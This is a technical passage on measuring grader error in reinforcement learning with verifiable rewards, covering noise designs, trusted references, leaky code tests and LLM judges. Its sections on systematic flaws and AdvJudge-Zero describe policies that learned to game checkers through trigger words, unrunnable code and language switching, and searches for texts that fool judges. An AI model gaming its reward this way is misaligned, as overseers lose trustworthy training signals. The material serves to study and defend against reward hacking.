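The same study also applied a 10% flip rate in four ways. The table gives the score on held-out problems at the last evaluation, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What one random draw inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All tests for all outputs in the group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test for all outputs in the group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
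| All tests for one output | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| One test for one output | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Most of the noisy conditions had only one or two runs, so the exact ranking may not replicate. But there is good reason to expect differences between the four methods, because they affect the comparisons within a group quite differently, even though they all give the same expected reward for a given output.

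Inverting all the rewards in a group exactly reverses its advantages. At a 10% rate, nine groups in ten have correct advantages and one has reversed advantages, so the average advantage is 80% of the clean one and has the same sign. If each output is inverted independently at that rate, about 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one inverted output. That output receives a misleading advantage and also shifts the mean and standard deviation used to compute the other 15 advantages. If each test result is altered independently, 27% of programs have at least one altered result, and the reward usually changes by only a third.

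What each random draw applies to matters even more if the reward is all-or-nothing. Flipping each of three test results with a probability of 10% would then reject 27% of fully correct programs. It would also reward 8.1% of programs that fail exactly one test and 0.1% of those that fail all three. The configuration file would list only the flip probability, 0.10, which matches none of these error rates.

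Measuring both error rates reveals that discrepancy, but not whether the two kinds of error occur together. Plesner and colleagues also ran a series meant to compare false positives with false negatives. For each group, one draw decided whether to turn all failed tests into passes, and an independent draw decided whether to turn all passes into failures. If only one change happens, every output in the group gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero. If both happen, the advantages reverse. With both rates at 10%, 81% of groups keep their original advantages, 18% have zero advantages and 1% have reversed advantages. The main series used a single draw for both changes, so at the same rates 90% of groups are unchanged and 10% are reversed.

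Swapping the false positive and false negative rates doesn't change the mix of intact, erased and reversed groups. An arm with 30% false positives and 5% false negatives gives the policy essentially the same distribution of advantages as an arm with 5% and 30%. The two arms peaked at 0.905 and 0.900. Comparing them could not have shown whether false positives do more harm, even though error counts from the logs would have matched the assigned rates in both arms. Plesner and colleagues point this out themselves.

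So a check on grader reliability should cover the advantages as well as the rewards. Xin recomputed the advantages of logged episodes under four rule-based graders and counted the groups in which at least one output's advantage changed sign between two graders. The highest share for any pair of graders was 0.83% of groups. Comparing each grader with the correct labels instead would show how often training pushed an output the wrong way. The check would also need to count the groups whose advantages the errors erased.

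Two other details of the noise code can change the treatment. In the programming experiments, the flips did not affect the 0.25 penalty for missing code blocks, so the rewards still trained the model to format its answers even at a 50% flip rate, where the test results carry no information. The code also drew new flips each time a prompt was repeated. If it had drawn them once and kept them, the error rate would have been the same, but the grader would have rewarded the same mistake on every pass through the data.

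The required sample size also depends on how many outputs each random draw covers. If one draw covers a whole group, the grader accepts either all of the group's wrong outputs or none of them, so telling a 5% false-acceptance rate from a 15% rate requires wrong outputs from about 140 different groups, however many outputs each group contains.

### Error rates that move during the run

Random flips occur at a fixed rate set in code, but an ordinary grader's error rate depends on what it grades. Suppose a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers in plain text and 60% of wrong answers laid out as a table. If 10% of the policy's wrong answers are tables, the false-positive rate is 7.8%. If the policy shifts to using tables for half of them, the rate rises to 31%, with no change to the grader. So although the false-positive rate doesn't depend on how many outputs are correct, it changes with the kinds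 of wrong outputs the policy produces. An audit on another policy's outputs, or on last month's, can therefore give a rate far from the actual one during training.

Evidence that a grader's error rate changes during training is limited. The largest shift in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from a grader that judged answers without a reference. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83% as stronger models produced the answers. It also rejected 49% of correct answers on hard problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. But the study of this grader compared different models and did not follow one policy through training.

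Some results come from training runs. When a policy's own majority vote supplied the reward, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps. With a weak medical grader, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%, though a change in the policy's quality could account for some of the rise. By contrast, incomplete programming tests let some wrong programs through but did not let through more of them over 800 steps.

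For graders that compare an answer with a reference, Gupta and Joshi call drift a hypothesis. Xin cites one supporting finding, that rule-based graders reject correct answers more often when they come from stronger models, because those models format them in more varied ways. This too is a comparison between models. Rad and colleagues allow for drift in their theory by reading J as the direction of learning at a given moment, so a run could in principle begin with a helpful grader and end with a harmful one.

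A researcher who doesn't know whether the grader's error rates will drift has to measure them at least twice, on outputs from the beginning and the end of the run. If the two measurements differ, the arm has no single delivered level, and the report should give both. Scoring a fixed set of outputs at both times as well would help explain the difference. If the rates on the fixed set changed, the grader or its settings changed. If only the rates on fresh outputs changed, the policy changed.

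Gupta and Joshi put this measurement at the centre of a reporting protocol, which the following table condenses.

| Theme | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Identity, version, answer-extraction settings and coverage; what unit it judges; its output cap; the evaluation grader separately |
| Grader error | Both error rates, or J and its uncertainty, measured early and late in the run on what the policy itself produced; the structure of the noise, with tests of each kind of error separately; adversarial probes of model-based graders; the rate of invalid responses |
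| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; success with one attempt and with several; variation between seeds |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; baselines with random and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model and a probe for contamination; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without labels | Accuracy of the rewards themselves against known answers, beyond the accuracy of the substitute labels |
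| Data and release | Audited reference labels; training examples from other models, filtered on true reward; published verdicts and code |

J alone is not enough for a manipulation check. If the false-positive rate is five points too high and the false-negative rate is five points too low, J stays at its intended value, but the policy may still learn at a different speed according to the gap formula. Reporting the counts behind both rates and the number of prompts they came from lets readers calculate the uncertainty. With 400 correct and 600 wrong outputs and the error rates of the worked example, the 95% interval for J is about 0.82 to 0.88 if the errors are independent, and about 0.78 to 0.92 with the correction for groups of eight.

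## Comparing the grader with a trusted reference

Measuring both error rates requires knowing which outputs were correct, and the grader's own verdicts can't establish that. The researcher needs a trusted reference, which is slower or more expensive than the grader and isn't used in training. If the reference supplied the reward, the policy could adapt to the reference's mistakes as it can to the grader's.

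When the experimenter plants the errors, part of the reference already exists. The training code computes clean verdicts and then flips some of them, so a log of both the clean verdict and the final reward for each output shows which verdicts were flipped. However, the log identifies only the planted errors, not the clean grader's own mistakes. If the clean grader rewards 10% of wrong outputs and the code then rewards 20% of the wrong outputs it rejected, the delivered false-positive rate is 28%. The log would show only the 20% flip rate, so measuring the full 28% requires an outside reference.

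### Building a reference

For programming tasks, the usual reference is a larger set of tests that the policy never trains on. More tests catch more wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that pass rates on HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems, fell by up to 28.9% when Liu and colleagues (2023) expanded its tests by a factor of 80. But the tests need correct answers, and about 11% of HumanEval's own solutions were wrong. New tests can also be worse than the old ones. Rajan (2026) audited tests that a language model had written to repair weak ones and found 61.9% of the new tests defective.

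Programs that check mathematical answers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. In an audit by Xin that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the stored one but written differently. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more. A researcher who uses such a checker as the reference should therefore record its exact settings.

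A proof checker such as Lean is much stricter, because it verifies every step of a formal proof. But it establishes only that the proof supports the formal statement, which someone has to translate from the original problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) reported 4,833 faults in five collections of formal problems, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were so empty that proving them meant nothing, and others were impossible to prove. One system that translated answers automatically before proving them had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

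People can also judge the outputs. This is slow, so researchers tend to save it for cases where automatic checks disagree. The judges need written rules because many tasks are ambiguous. A stronger language model is cheaper than human judges and can judge answers that no test or proof covers, but it may make the same mistakes as the grader.

### How reference errors pass for grader errors

Suppose a policy produces 600 wrong and 400 right outputs, and the grader judges every one correctly. The reference rejects all the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, so it labels 640 outputs wrong. The grader rewarded 40 of those, so its apparent false-positive rate is 40/640, or 6.25%, even though it made no mistakes.

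The apparent rate also rises as the policy improves. If 800 outputs are right and 200 are wrong, the same reference rejects 80 of the right ones, so the perfect grader's apparent false-positive rate is 80/280, or 28.6%. So with a faulty reference, even the false-positive rate depends on how many outputs are correct.

Let c be the share of outputs that are right and b the share of right outputs that the reference rejects. If the reference never accepts a wrong output, and its mistakes are independent of the grader's, then

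$$\text{apparent FPR} = \frac{\text{FPR} \times (1-c) + (1-\text{FNR}) \times b \times c}{(1-c) + b \times c}$$

This can reverse a comparison between two arms. Suppose the control arm has a perfect grader and a policy that is right 80% of the time. The other arm has a grader with a 10% false-positive rate and a 5% false-negative rate, and its policy is right 20% of the time. With b at 10%, the apparent false-positive rate is 28.6% for the perfect grader and 12.1% for the flawed one. If both graders instead score the same outputs, 40% of which are right, the apparent rates are 6.25% and 15.3%. Both are too high, but the order is correct and the difference is about nine points instead of the true ten.

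A reference can also accept wrong outputs, and the effect on the grader's apparent false-positive rate depends on whether the grader accepts the same ones. Suppose the grader rewards 60 of 600 wrong outputs. If the reference accepts a random tenth of the 600, the 540 it rejects include about 54 of the grader's 60 mistakes, so the apparent rate is still about 10%. If the reference accepts exactly the 60 that the grader rewarded, the apparent rate is zero.

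If people read the cases where the grader and the reference disagree, they can avoid counting the reference's mistakes against the grader. They will still miss mistakes that both made, so the researcher also has to read a random sample of the cases where both gave the same verdict.

### Which verdicts to recheck

If it is impractical to run the reference on every output, the researcher can sample the accepted and rejected outputs separately, then divide each count by the fraction sampled. Skipping that division can badly distort the error rates. For example, a grader might accept 380 of 400 right outputs and 60 of 600 wrong ones. A researcher who rechecks all 440 accepted outputs but only a tenth of the 560 rejected ones would find 60 wrong outputs among the accepted and about 54 in the rejected sample. Without scaling, the false-positive rate would appear to be 60/114, or 53%. Scaling the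 54 up to 540 gives the true rate of 60/600, or 10%.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, applied this kind of sampling during training. Their grader was a set of rules for comparing mathematical answers, which tends to reject correct answers in unexpected formats. At each step they sent a random fraction q of the rejected outputs to TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to recognize such cases. If TinyV overturned F rejections and the rules had accepted A outputs, they estimated the false-negative rate as

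$$\widehat{\text{FNR}} = \frac{F/q}{F/q + A}$$

They also added a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and averaged the estimate over recent steps so it would track changes in the policy. Gupta and Joshi report a rechecked fraction of about 10%.

Suppose the rules accept 360 of 400 right answers and reject all 600 wrong ones. If TinyV checks a tenth of the 640 rejections, it should overturn about four of those 64. Multiplying by ten gives 40 false negatives, so the estimated rate is 40/400, or 10%. But a single step could easily turn up two such cases or six, which would give 5.3% or 14.3%, so the estimate needs to be averaged over steps.

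The estimate relies on two assumptions. One is that the outputs the grader accepted are correct. This is reasonable for a grader that applies strict rules. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard mathematics test and accepted no wrong ones. The assumption would not be reasonable for an experiment that deliberately adds false positives.

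The other assumption, that every overturned rejection was a real mistake, is much less safe. In the same measurement, a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If the second checker had those error rates in the example above, it would accept about 34 of the 40 wrongly rejected answers, but also about 202 of the 600 wrong ones (after scaling). The estimated false-negative rate would then be close to 40% instead of 10%. TinyV may be far more accurate, but Gupta and Joshi note that its false-positive rate is unreported.

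Cai and colleagues' training results give some reason for doubt. In one condition, they gave a reward whenever TinyV overturned a rejection. Average scores were lower than with the rules alone for three of the four models, although restoring rewards to correct answers should have helped. When they used TinyV's verdicts only to estimate the false-negative rate and adjusted the training updates for it, scores were 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the rules alone. For a manipulation check, the researcher should log the rechecks without using them in training.

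### Labels that were meant to be wrong

Errors in the reference can also spoil a treatment before training starts. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied training on wrong answer keys in *Noisy data is destructive to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong labels were a model's answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of them were actually correct. In some cases the original answer key was incomplete, and in others the check had failed to recognize that two answers were equal.

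An arm trained on such labels has an assigned rate of 100% wrong labels but a delivered rate of 83.6%. An arm assigned 50% wrong labels would have a delivered rate of about 42%. The correct labels probably affect training more than their number suggests, because the model has already produced those answers and can be properly rewarded for them from the start. If the model improved, a researcher might conclude that it had learned from entirely wrong labels, when about one in six was correct.

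Labels that really are wrong do seem to be harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that answer keys built from the model's own errors lowered scores on five mathematics benchmarks by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all were. The only remedy they found that worked was to verify the labels again. The control arm's labels also need to be verified again, because the original labels can contain many errors. In a sample of tasks that ask a model to turn a question into a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

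### One set of tasks, two sets of tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared a grader with a reference throughout training, and specified the main analyses in writing before collecting the data. The tasks were 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. In one arm, a program earned a reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from the MBPP+ extension, about 105 per task. The arms were otherwise the same, with five random seeds each, 400 training steps and groups of eight programs per task. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B.

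A false positive in this study is a program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones. For 313 of the 378 tasks in the collection, the extra set contains none of the original tests. The extra tests are an outside reference only in the first arm, because in the second they determine the reward. Checking the second arm's grader against them would give an error rate of zero by construction. The original tests offer a partial check in that arm, and they reject about 1.25% of the programs that the extra tests rewarded.

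Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and calculated each task's leakiness, which is the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. Across 216 tasks, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.85) with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the tasks in the same order. The correlation was 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. The other two models had correlations of 0.81 and 0.70.

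On the 77 tasks that the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. This gap of 43.8 percentage points (90% interval 43.1 to 44.6) shows that the model was exposed to the flaw during training, mostly on the tasks the audit had marked.

Neither the correlation nor the gap shows that the extra tests were right. An extra test that rejects correct programs does so both before and during training, so the task looks leaky both times and the correlation is stronger.

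Sixteen samples were also too few to rule out false positives on a task. False positives appeared during training on 74 tasks where the audit had found none. For one task with no measured leakiness, only four programs had passed the original tests, and finding no false positives among four programs is compatible with a true leakiness of up to 60%.

### Three shares from one count

Zhang reports false positives as 8.82% in some places and about 15% in others. Both figures are correct, because 8.82% is a share of all episodes and 15% is a share of rewarded episodes. In the first arm, 49.97% of all episodes produced a program that passed both sets of tests and 8.82% produced a false positive, so 58.79% earned a reward, and 8.82/58.79 is 15.0%. One sentence in the paper describes the 8.82% as a share of rewarded episodes, but that can't be right. In the second arm, 50.42% of episodes earned a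 reward, so the 8.37-point difference in training reward that Zhang reports is only possible if the first arm's figure was 58.79%.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader marked correct, so it differs from both figures. About half of the episodes in the first arm failed the extra tests, so the rate there is about 18%.

| False positives as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
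| All episodes | 8.8% |
| Rewarded episodes (the false-positive share) | 15.0% |
| Episodes that fail the extra tests (the false-positive rate) | about 18% |

If a configuration file specified a false-positive rate of 15%, a researcher could easily take the 15.0% in the second row as confirmation.

### How many of the false positives were wrong programs

All three figures depend on the extra tests being correct. Zhang had planned a blind hand check of 24 apparent false positives before the main runs, but voided it because eight of the verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests rather than on whether the program worked. The scoring software gave the same verdicts as the official version on all 24. Zhang then checked 20 programs already labelled as truly wrong, and closer evidence overturned six of the labels.

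Numbers in the plan implied that the second check had about a 1% chance of passing, but Zhang worked this out only afterwards. From then on, a check could go ahead only if a published calculation showed that it would pass at least 80% of the time with sound labels. That is a good rule for any manipulation check with a pass mark, because otherwise a failure may be weak evidence about what the check was supposed to test.

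Zhang then stopped sampling and classified all 2,821 false positives from the main model. Written rules for individual tasks, each signed by a human adjudicator, separated programs that were wrong from those that failed for some other reason. Some of the extra tests were themselves wrong. One task is to find the longest run of capital letters in a text. The tests take their expected answers from a stored solution that has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests require a wrong answer and a correct program always fails. For "Aaa", they expect 0, although the text has a run of one capital letter.

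Other cases are harder to judge. In a task about balanced brackets, one extra test uses an empty text, and the instructions don't specify whether an empty text counts as balanced. 60 of the 81 programs failed only that test. In another task, programs must remove names that start with a lowercase letter, but the stored solution also removes names with a capital letter after the first letter, so programs that follow the instructions fail 38 of the task's 111 tests. Some other programs gave the right answer, but too slowly for the larger inputs.

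Under the first set of rules, 68.84% of the false positives were truly wrong programs. As the adjudicator found more defects in the tests, the share fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57%, or 1,342 programs. Each revision could only reduce the number of programs counted as wrong, and so weaken the claim that training had rewarded wrong code. The final figure is therefore more believable as a lower estimate, but a rule that excluded too many programs would have gone unnoticed.

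The 47.57% share is still quite uncertain (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%) because a few tasks supply many of the programs. If every task counts equally, the share is 80.8%, which suggests that defective tests on a small number of tasks produced a large part of the excused programs. The share was 45.4% for the DeepSeek model and 62.8% for the Llama model, whose programs had the least thorough audit.

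The correction roughly halves the delivered level. Truly wrong programs that earned a reward were about 4.2% of all episodes instead of 8.8%. If the excused programs count as correct and everything that failed both sets of tests counts as wrong, the false-positive rate drops from about 18% to about 9%. The 9% still isn't the complete error rate, because nobody adjudicated the programs that passed both sets, and some of those may be wrong too.

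### What the leaky tests did to the model

The false positives had little measurable effect on the main model's ability. Zhang tested both arms on 292 tasks outside the training set, scoring every program with extra tests. After 400 steps, the arm trained on the extra tests was 0.20 percentage points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Under the plan, a loss of up to 1.5 points counted as negligible, and the upper limit of the estimated loss was 0.75.

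That margin was generous, because training had improved the main model by only about two points on these tasks (gains of 2.3 to 2.9 on the MBPP exercises and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval). A loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of that gain, and even 0.75 points is more than a third of it. The experiment gives good evidence that the leaky tests didn't ruin training, but much weaker evidence that they did no harm. Zhang acknowledges that five seeds can't reliably detect a true difference of between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

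There was no sign of uptake either. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The flaw could have shaped the model, because in 11.9% of the groups with any rewarded program, every rewarded program was a false positive and so false positives received all the positive advantage. But the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. Of the 11 recurring wrong outputs Zhang examined, nine appeared in the untrained models' false positives at least as often as in the trained models'.

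Zhang extended training of the two smaller models to 800 steps and again found no growth. The result is fairly convincing for the DeepSeek model, but for the Llama model the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

One result does point to harm. On the 47 test tasks that the audit marked as leaky, the arm trained on the original tests was 1.60 points behind. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference for the DeepSeek model was 1.39 points in the opposite direction.

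The two arms also differed in false negatives, since the extra tests reject some correct programs. The study used only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and very short programs. A larger model, or one with more steps in which to come across a flaw, might behave quite differently. Zhang, the sole author, discloses that language models wrote and ran the code and drafted the paper. Zhang signed the plans and ruled on individual tasks.

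### Asking a stronger model instead

Few researchers will want to judge thousands of programs themselves, so they may ask a stronger language model to do it. In an exploratory part of the study, Zhang asked two such models to judge, without running the code, whether programs written by the smaller trained models were correct. Each judge's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen wrong program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.6 scored 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.89 to 0.90, but the DeepSeek figure is safer to rely on because GPT-5.6 had been exposed to some of the project's files earlier.

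The judges were much worse at judging programs by strong models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on its own programs, and another model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, scored 0.64 on its own. Each scored 0.59 on the other's programs, so the programs seem to have been hard for both models to judge, rather than each model being especially bad at spotting its own mistakes. Defective tests could account for part of the drop, because the labels come from the same two sets of tests, and strong models probably make fewer real mistakes for the tests to catch.

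A panel of judges helps less than you might expect from its size. If nine independent judges were each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict would be right 98% of the time. However, Gupta and Joshi report that Kohli (2026), in *Nine judges, two effective votes*, found that nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula used earlier for correlated outputs in a group, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Cleverer ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, although another study had more success with a method that models the judges' shared biases.

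Shared mistakes are especially worrying if the grader is a language model. The policy may learn to produce the outputs that language models wrongly accept, and keeping the reference out of training is then not enough to protect it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict also fooled the stronger judge used as the reference. One such policy reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. A researcher relying on that reference would have seen it agree with the grader and had no reason to suspect either.

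## Testing the grader on exploits held back from its design

Comparing the grader with a trusted reference reveals mistakes only in the outputs the researcher checks, which usually come from the current policy. This makes it easy to miss a flaw that the policy rarely triggers. If one in every 1,000 wrong answers triggers the flaw and the grader makes no other mistakes, a random check of 300 wrong answers has a 74% chance of finding no false positives. The policy may later learn to trigger the flaw in nearly every answer.

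Two arms with the same grader error rate early on can still train very differently later if one grader has flaws that the model learns to exploit. A researcher can look for these flaws directly by collecting exploits, which are outputs that earn reward without doing the task, and giving them to the grader. Some of these should be held-out exploits, which nobody used to build, tune or harden the grader, because a grader will usually do well on the exploits its designer had in mind.

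### Random and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. An error is systematic if it depends on the question or on a property of the output, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce or avoid a word that affects the grader's errors, but it can change the probability of a random error only by changing whether its output is correct.

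They compared the two kinds on a task with exact answers, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model made four attempts at each of 64 questions. Both models began at about 20% correct. A checker with one planted flaw supplied the reward, while a perfect checker recorded the true accuracy throughout. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions after training.

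| Planted flaw | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rewards a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rewards answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Rewards any answer with a certain conversational opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
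| Rewards any answer with a certain word from programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector.

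Systematic false positives were much worse. With the checker that rewarded near misses, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, which left the models little to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving. The programming word did more harm, because the models learned to write out a program they could not run and then put an arbitrary number in the answer box. With the opening word, they mostly kept reasoning correctly and only added the word at the start.

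Youden's J would not have predicted the collapse, because J can't be negative for a checker that never rejects a correct answer.

The checker's initial error rate was also a poor guide to how the models would turn out. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse than when it accepted near misses on both sides. A likely reason is that the one-sided reward pushed the models towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

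The main results held across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern. But these results all came from one arithmetic task with deliberately simple grader flaws, and graders in ordinary use may have several flaws at once.

### Which triggers do damage

The opening word and the programming word are the same kind of flaw, so something else must explain why one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse. Egashira and colleagues propose two factors. One is how often the trigger already appears in the model's outputs before training. The other is its conditional advantage, which measures whether outputs with the trigger tend to be better or worse than the model's other attempts at the same question:

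$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of outputs containing trigger t, and A* is the advantage each output would have under a perfect grader. In a group of eight outputs with four correct answers, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 3)/4, or −0.5.

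To test this, they sampled 10,240 outputs from a model before training and picked three-token phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 copies of the model, each with a checker that rewarded a different phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| What the phrase does | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes an addition step | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
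| Introduces the first addition | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Announces a check of the work | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| Repeats the question's instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau. The common phrase with a negative conditional advantage became dominant, and the model ended up repeating its instructions and never answering. The rarer one died out before doing harm, because the reward for correct answers worked against it. Gupta and Joshi say the damage follows the product of frequency and conditional advantage, but that product doesn't rank even these four phrases correctly by damage, so the two numbers need to be reported separately.

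A researcher can calculate both before training, using the starting model and a trusted reference. They are less useful for triggers that never appear in the sample, because conditional advantage is undefined for them.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When the programming word earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it and trained almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. However, Egashira and colleagues give no cause, and their conditional advantage comes from the perfect grader, so it doesn't depend on how often the flawed grader gives an undeserved reward.

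The expected rewards suggest a different explanation. If a trigger always works, a wrong answer that contains it earns as much as a correct one. If it works half the time, the wrong answer earns 0.5 on average, and honest attempts earn more once the policy gets more than half of the questions right. The policy began at about 20%, so the trigger would have earned more at first, and honest accuracy must have risen before use of the trigger could spread. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, Qwen started to collapse, then began to recover after about step 100. This fits the explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

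### Collecting and splitting the exploits

The test itself is fairly simple, provided that the researcher decides which exploits to hold back before anyone works on the grader.

1. Collect exploits from published audits, logs of earlier runs, automated searches and people who try to fool the grader. Confirm with the trusted reference that each output really is wrong.
2. Group them by type, according to the feature that makes the grader accept them. Blank answers, claims of success, imitations of the grader's prompt and changes to the test file would be four types.
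3. Assign whole types either to building the grader or to testing it.
4. Build or harden the grader using only the building types.
5. Give the held-out types to the grader of every arm, using the same questions and the same number of exploits of each type. Include some correct answers too.
6. Report how many exploits of each type each grader accepted, and how many correct answers.

Confirming that the outputs are wrong takes effort. In one automated search, 491 of 526 apparent exploits contained the right answer, so the grader had correctly accepted them. Step 5 includes correct answers because a grader can resist every exploit by rejecting nearly everything.

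If the grader in one arm has a planted flaw, the researcher should leave exploits of that type out when hardening the graders, then test every arm's grader on them. The flawed grader should accept these exploits at the assigned rate, and the reliable grader should reject them. The two graders should give similar results on all other types of exploit. If they don't, the treatment changed more than the researcher intended.

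An average over types would hide this. Suppose there are five types, and the flawed grader accepts every exploit of the planted type and none of the others. Its average acceptance rate is 20%, the same as for a grader that accepts a fifth of the exploits of each type, but exploiting the planted flaw would work much more reliably for a policy.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. One exploit can have dozens of variants that differ by a space or a punctuation mark. If the researcher shuffles all the variants and sets aside a random fifth, nearly every type will end up on both sides of the split. The grader can then pass by recognizing variants of what it has already seen, and its score will overstate how it would do on a type that nobody thought of. (The held-out types also count as held out only once. If the researcher improves the grader after seeing the results, the next test needs new types.)

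### What hardened judges still accepted

Li, Wu and Liu (2025) show in *AdvJudge-Zero* how large the overstatement can be. They studied language models that judge whether an answer matches a reference answer, and used an automated search to find short pieces of text that a judge would accept in place of a whole solution. They then trained the judges to reject such text. One judge, Omni-Judge, is based on a Llama model. They trained it on exploits from Llama models and tested it on exploits from both Llama and other model families.

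The two middle columns show the percentage of questions on which the judge accepted at least one exploit from the pool. The Llama pool had 265 exploits and the other pool had 572.

| Exploits used to harden Omni-Judge | Llama pool | Other families | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% | at least 98.5% |
| All 265, in their original proportions | 0.0% | 32.3% | 100% |
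| All 265, with equal weight for each of nine types | 0.2% | 10.0% | 100% |
| The ten that worked on the most questions | 1.3% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Ten spread across the types | 0.1% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Five, one from each of five common types | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |

The judge hardened on the ten most effective exploits rejected nearly all of the 255 or more exploits in the 265-exploit Llama pool that were not used to harden it. A researcher who had split the exploits by instance would therefore have considered it close to perfect. But it did far worse than the unhardened judge on exploits from other families. The judge hardened on five exploits accepted the fewest exploits in the other pool, but it also rejected a sixth of correct answers.

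Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of exploit types. Two types supplied 230 of the 265 exploits, so training on the original proportions mostly taught the judge about those two. On one of the four test datasets, 99% of the held-out successes came from a single type that was very rare in the Llama pool.

The evidence is weaker than a split by exploit type would give, because Li and colleagues held out model families, and the types overlap between families. The judge trained with equal weights had one or two examples of even the rarest types in its training data, so its 10% doesn't measure how it would do on a new type. The pools also differ in size, and a larger pool gives the judge more chances to accept something. The results for the small selections come from one training run each, so their exact ranking is doubtful.

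Hardening can generalize well. After hardening, a judge based on Qwen3-30B accepted at least one exploit from other families on only 0.4% of questions, down from 98.3%, even with the original proportions. Omni-Judge also rejected almost all of the building exploits after hardening, so only the held-out exploits showed the difference between the two judges.

Li and colleagues later searched two unhardened models again and found 3,954 new exploits. Omni-Judge accepted 31% of these after hardening on the original proportions and about 12% after hardening with equal weights. But when they searched the hardened judges themselves, they found no exploits. Gupta and Joshi report that the hardened judges still accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the new exploits, but they don't mention the unsuccessful searches.

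For Omni-Judge, the unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. Even before hardening, a search on that judge found only 35 real exploits, none of which worked on more than one question, yet exploits from other models fooled it easily. So a researcher should search several models for exploits before concluding that a grader is sound.

Acceptance rates also depend on the form of the exploit. The percentages in the table are for exploits that replace the entire answer. When Li and colleagues appended exploits to an ordinary wrong solution instead, the average acceptance rate was 58.1% for unhardened Omni-Judge and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. A policy might produce either form, so it makes sense to test both.

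### Flaws that the policy did not use

Feeding exploits to the grader measures availability, meaning which exploits the grader would reward if the policy produced them. Uptake is separate, as it was with Zhang's leaky tests, and the researcher has to measure it by counting how often each type of exploit appears in the training logs over time.

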